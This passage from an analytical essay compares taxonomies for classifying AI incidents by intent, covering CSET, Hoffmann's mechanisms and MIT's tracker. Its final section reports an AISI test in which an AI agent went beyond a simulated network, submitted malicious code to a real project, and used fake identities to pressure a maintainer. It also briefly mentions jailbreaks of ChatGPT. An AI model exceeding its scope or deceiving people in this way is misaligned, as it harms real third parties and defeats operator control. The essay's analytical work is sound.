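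Zwetsloot and Dafoe call their alternative a structural perspective. It concerns the incentives that lead even competent, well-meaning people to take risks, and how technology changes those incentives. They compare it to studying why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche rather than what set the avalanche off.

Adding a "Structural" label to the Intent field would not solve the problem. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, explains that structure is a way of looking at a risk and can overlap with both accident and misuse. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. The Uber crash involved some incompetence as well as bad incentives, so recording both would require a separate field for incentives.

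Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, went further and asked people to stop drawing the distinction without caveats. He was writing about existential risk, here the risk that AI causes human extinction, which he expected to come from reckless or negligent deployment. He argued that calling the result an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and absolves the developers, while calling it misuse suggests that someone set out to cause it, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thought most people were selfish enough to accept some of this risk for a large personal benefit.

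Many of the replies to Krueger's post were about the word "accident". Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to suggest that nobody in particular had done wrong, and Krueger conceded that this was a good point. Steven Byrnes noted that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear plant accident used the word and still assigned plenty of blame. But Olivier Coutu said that road safety specialists were abandoning "accident" because it sounds like an excuse.

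Another reader suggested "recklessness" as a replacement. Rob Bensinger objected that researchers would examine their own feelings, notice nothing reckless and conclude that they had nothing to worry about. He preferred to focus on the properties of the AI. His objection also applies to any incident field that depends on a company's state of mind, because its staff can sincerely report that they never felt careless.

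Byrnes wanted to keep some distinction between an AI that kills people against its operators' wishes and one that kills people because its operators wanted it to. Newcomers often assume that only the second is realistic. But he ended up agreeing with Krueger that accident and misuse are a poor pair of categories for extinction risk. If two countries fought a war with advanced AI and humanity died in the crossfire, he would not necessarily call it either one.

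The argument has not settled how people use the words. A later forum post, *Proposal*, recommended the term "accident risk" for the danger from AI that does not share its makers' aims, and a reader replied with a link to Krueger's objections.

Krueger's complaint only partly applies to CSETv0. He wrote in the discussion that "a known side-effect is not an accident", and the Intent field's definition is mostly consistent with that. But CSETv0 labels unexpected malfunctions "Accident" however careless the company was, so his complaint still applies to those cases.

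### Hoffmann's six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann's 2025 brief for CSET classifies the same kind of event in more detail. She derived six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 incidents in the AIID, then checked them against a new random sample of 200. She classes three as intentional (harm by design, misuse and attacks) and three as unintentional (AI failures, failures of human oversight and integration harm). The table gives one of her examples for each mechanism and the label that the CSETv0 rule would probably produce. These labels are an interpretation of the rule, and neither Hoffmann nor CSET assigned them.

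| Mechanism | What happens | Example | Probable CSETv0 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude pictures of real people | Deliberate or expected |
| AI misuse | A user does harm with a system against its developer's intentions | Forum users imitated celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings | Either, depending on who ran the system and what they expected |
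| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker exploits a weakness in the system | Users wrote prompts that got round ChatGPT's safeguards | Usually Accident |
| AI failures | The system makes errors, malfunctions or gives biased results | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated disabled people's hours of home care | Accident |
| Failures of human oversight | People fail to catch or overrule a system's mistakes | Staff confirmed many of the cheating accusations that faulty voice software made against immigrants in Britain | Usually Accident |
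| Integration harm | A working system has harmful side effects where someone deploys it | Gunshot detectors in Chicago slowed the police response to emergency calls | Deliberate or expected |

Hoffmann classes attacks as intentional because the attacker means to do harm, while CSETv0 usually classes them as accidents because the operator did not expect the system's response. The reverse holds for integration harm, which Hoffmann classes as unintentional but the CSETv0 rule classes as "Deliberate or expected".

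In Chicago, for example, the police began using ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, in 2016. Over the next six years it led to about 70 dispatches a day, which Hoffmann describes as twice the earlier level. Officers were slower to set out for 911 calls, arrived later and were less likely to make an arrest. The system sent police to reported gunfire, as the department expected, and nobody wanted the response to emergency calls to get worse. The Starbucks schedules caused the same kind of harm, and Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that the company meant to cause its staff hardship. A reader who took "Deliberate or expected" to mean misuse would therefore mistake some ordinary uses of software for attempts to cause harm.

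Mechanisms within the same group also need different remedies. Lawmakers can ban a nudify app, but a developer will find it hard to stop misuse of a general model without also blocking legitimate use. A model often cannot distinguish a phishing email from an ordinary one, so a filter strict enough to block phishing will probably block some ordinary emails too. Among the unintentional mechanisms, better testing can reduce AI failures but does little about integration harm. Preventing that requires someone to consult the affected people before deployment. Failures of human oversight are even harder to fix, because explanations of a system's output sometimes make its supervisors' biases worse. A policymaker who knows only that a harm was unintentional therefore cannot tell which remedy it needs.

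AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents in Hoffmann's random sample, or about 45%. She could not determine whether 48 incidents were harm by design or misuse, because outsiders generally could not tell whether someone had built a model to cause harm or misused an existing one. The counts for all the mechanisms add up to more than 200 because an incident can involve several.

The mechanism in those 48 incidents is uncertain, but both possibilities are intentional, so at least 24% of the sample involved intentional harm. Under CSETv0, though, the mechanism could change the label, because a forger who built and ran the model would be a responsible party, while one who used someone else's service might not be.

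Hoffmann concludes that most incidents come from unintentional mechanisms. This conclusion depends partly on how she classifies borderline cases, such as those between harm by design and integration harm, which she treats as unintentional by default. That default could only have raised the unintentional share, and she does not say how many incidents it affected. She also thinks the press covers misuse of generative AI more readily than integration harm, which would have lowered the unintentional share.

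### MIT's intent labels

The MIT AI Risk Repository runs a tracker that applies its own categories to incidents in the AI Incident Database. A large language model reads the reports and assigns the labels. The tracker's intent label depends on whether the harm "is presented as occurring as an expected or unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal", according to the database's page for the Tesla robots. A separate Entity label records whether the main cause was a human, an AI or something else.

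The second label makes the first more useful. A scam would normally be labeled "Human" and "Intentional", and a malfunction "AI" and "Unintentional". Harm from a manager's careless deployment of a working system could be "Human" and "Unintentional", a combination that CSETv0 cannot express. But the definition of intent does not specify whose goal it means, and the words "is presented as" make the label depend on how journalists describe the incident.

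An early version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classified 51% of incidents as intentional. It attributed 35% of all incidents, and 57% of incidents from 2025, to malicious actors. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 incidents in the malicious group. A later version of the repository's charts still shows about half of incidents as intentional.

The 51% is hard to reconcile with Hoffmann's finding that most incidents are unintentional, although both describe the same database. Chance might explain some of the difference, since a share near one half in a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The definitions probably matter too, since MIT's classifier marked the Starbucks case "Intentional", while Hoffmann uses it as an example of unintentional harm.

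According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents classified as intentional rose each year from 2021 to 2025. The share that the classifier attributed to humans also rose, while the share it attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell. The accompanying text gives no yearly percentages, so it does not show whether the intentional share rose steadily or mostly in one or two years.

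The project says the classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. That is encouraging, but the project gives no figure, and experts may not often agree about intent. The project also warns that voluntary reporting inevitably introduces some sampling bias, and asks readers to treat the trends as indicative until further analysis confirms them.

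It would be tempting to set MIT's figures beside the four "Deliberate or expected" labels among CSETv0's 100 and conclude that deliberate harm has grown from 4% to about half. There are several reasons not to:

- An attack that surprises the operator can be an "Accident" under CSETv0's rule and "Intentional" under MIT's.
- CSET's annotators marked 24 incidents "Unclear". MIT's classifier may have given a definite answer in similar cases, as it did for Starbucks.
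- CSETv0's labels cover incidents that were in the database by July 2021, so they barely overlap with a trend that starts that year.
- Growing press interest in deepfakes would raise the intentional share even if the underlying harm stayed the same.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, consider it reasonable for a database to host several taxonomies, because they are used to answer different questions. However, their totals cannot be combined into a single series. It would be fairer to compare CSET's and MIT's labels for the 100 incidents that CSET labelled. Since the events would be the same, any difference would come from the definitions and the classifiers.

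A rising share of deliberate harms is also weak evidence about the number of accidents. If a database added 80 accidents and 20 deliberate harms in one year, then 80 accidents and 120 deliberate harms the next, the deliberate share would rise from 20% to 60% while the number of accidents stayed the same.

### When an AI agent attacks a real project

CSET designed the Intent field before AI systems could carry out long tasks by themselves. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, shows how the rule applies to such a system. In July 2026 AISI gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. To measure what the models could do, it had turned on internet access and turned off some of their safeguards.

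AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

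CSET had stopped annotating by then, so it did not label the incident. AISI is the obvious responsible party under the CSETv0 rule because it ran the test, and the AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists it as the deployer. The page lists Anthropic as a developer, which does not by itself amount to operational control. AISI wrote that the conduct occurred "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". If near misses count, as they seem to have for CSET's annotators, the label should be "Accident".

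The behaviour is better described narrowly, because the danger came from the part AISI did not expect, when an agent turned from a simulated network to real people. A broader description would support "Deliberate or expected", since AISI had asked the agents to attack something and observes in its report that agents explore routes their operators did not intend.

Calling the incident an "accident" would still leave out much of what AISI learned. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour during a run. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it had to exceed its scope to solve the task. Krueger's objection applies here because the label doesn't indicate that the operator could have reduced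 the risk.

The field also doesn't show that the agent planned the deception. Taking the model's own expectations into account might correct this, but they are hard to establish. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. In its written reasoning, the model often used invalid justifications to treat its targets as simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

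The model's expectations would not be a good basis for the label even if there were reliable evidence of them. An agent that plans its actions will usually behave roughly as it expects to, so almost any harm it caused would be "Deliberate or expected", even when its operators had lost control of it. The Intent field would then no longer separate an agent that obeyed a criminal from one that exceeded its instructions. It makes more sense to keep the operator's expectations as the test and record the agent's planning in a separate field, much as MIT records cause separately from intent.
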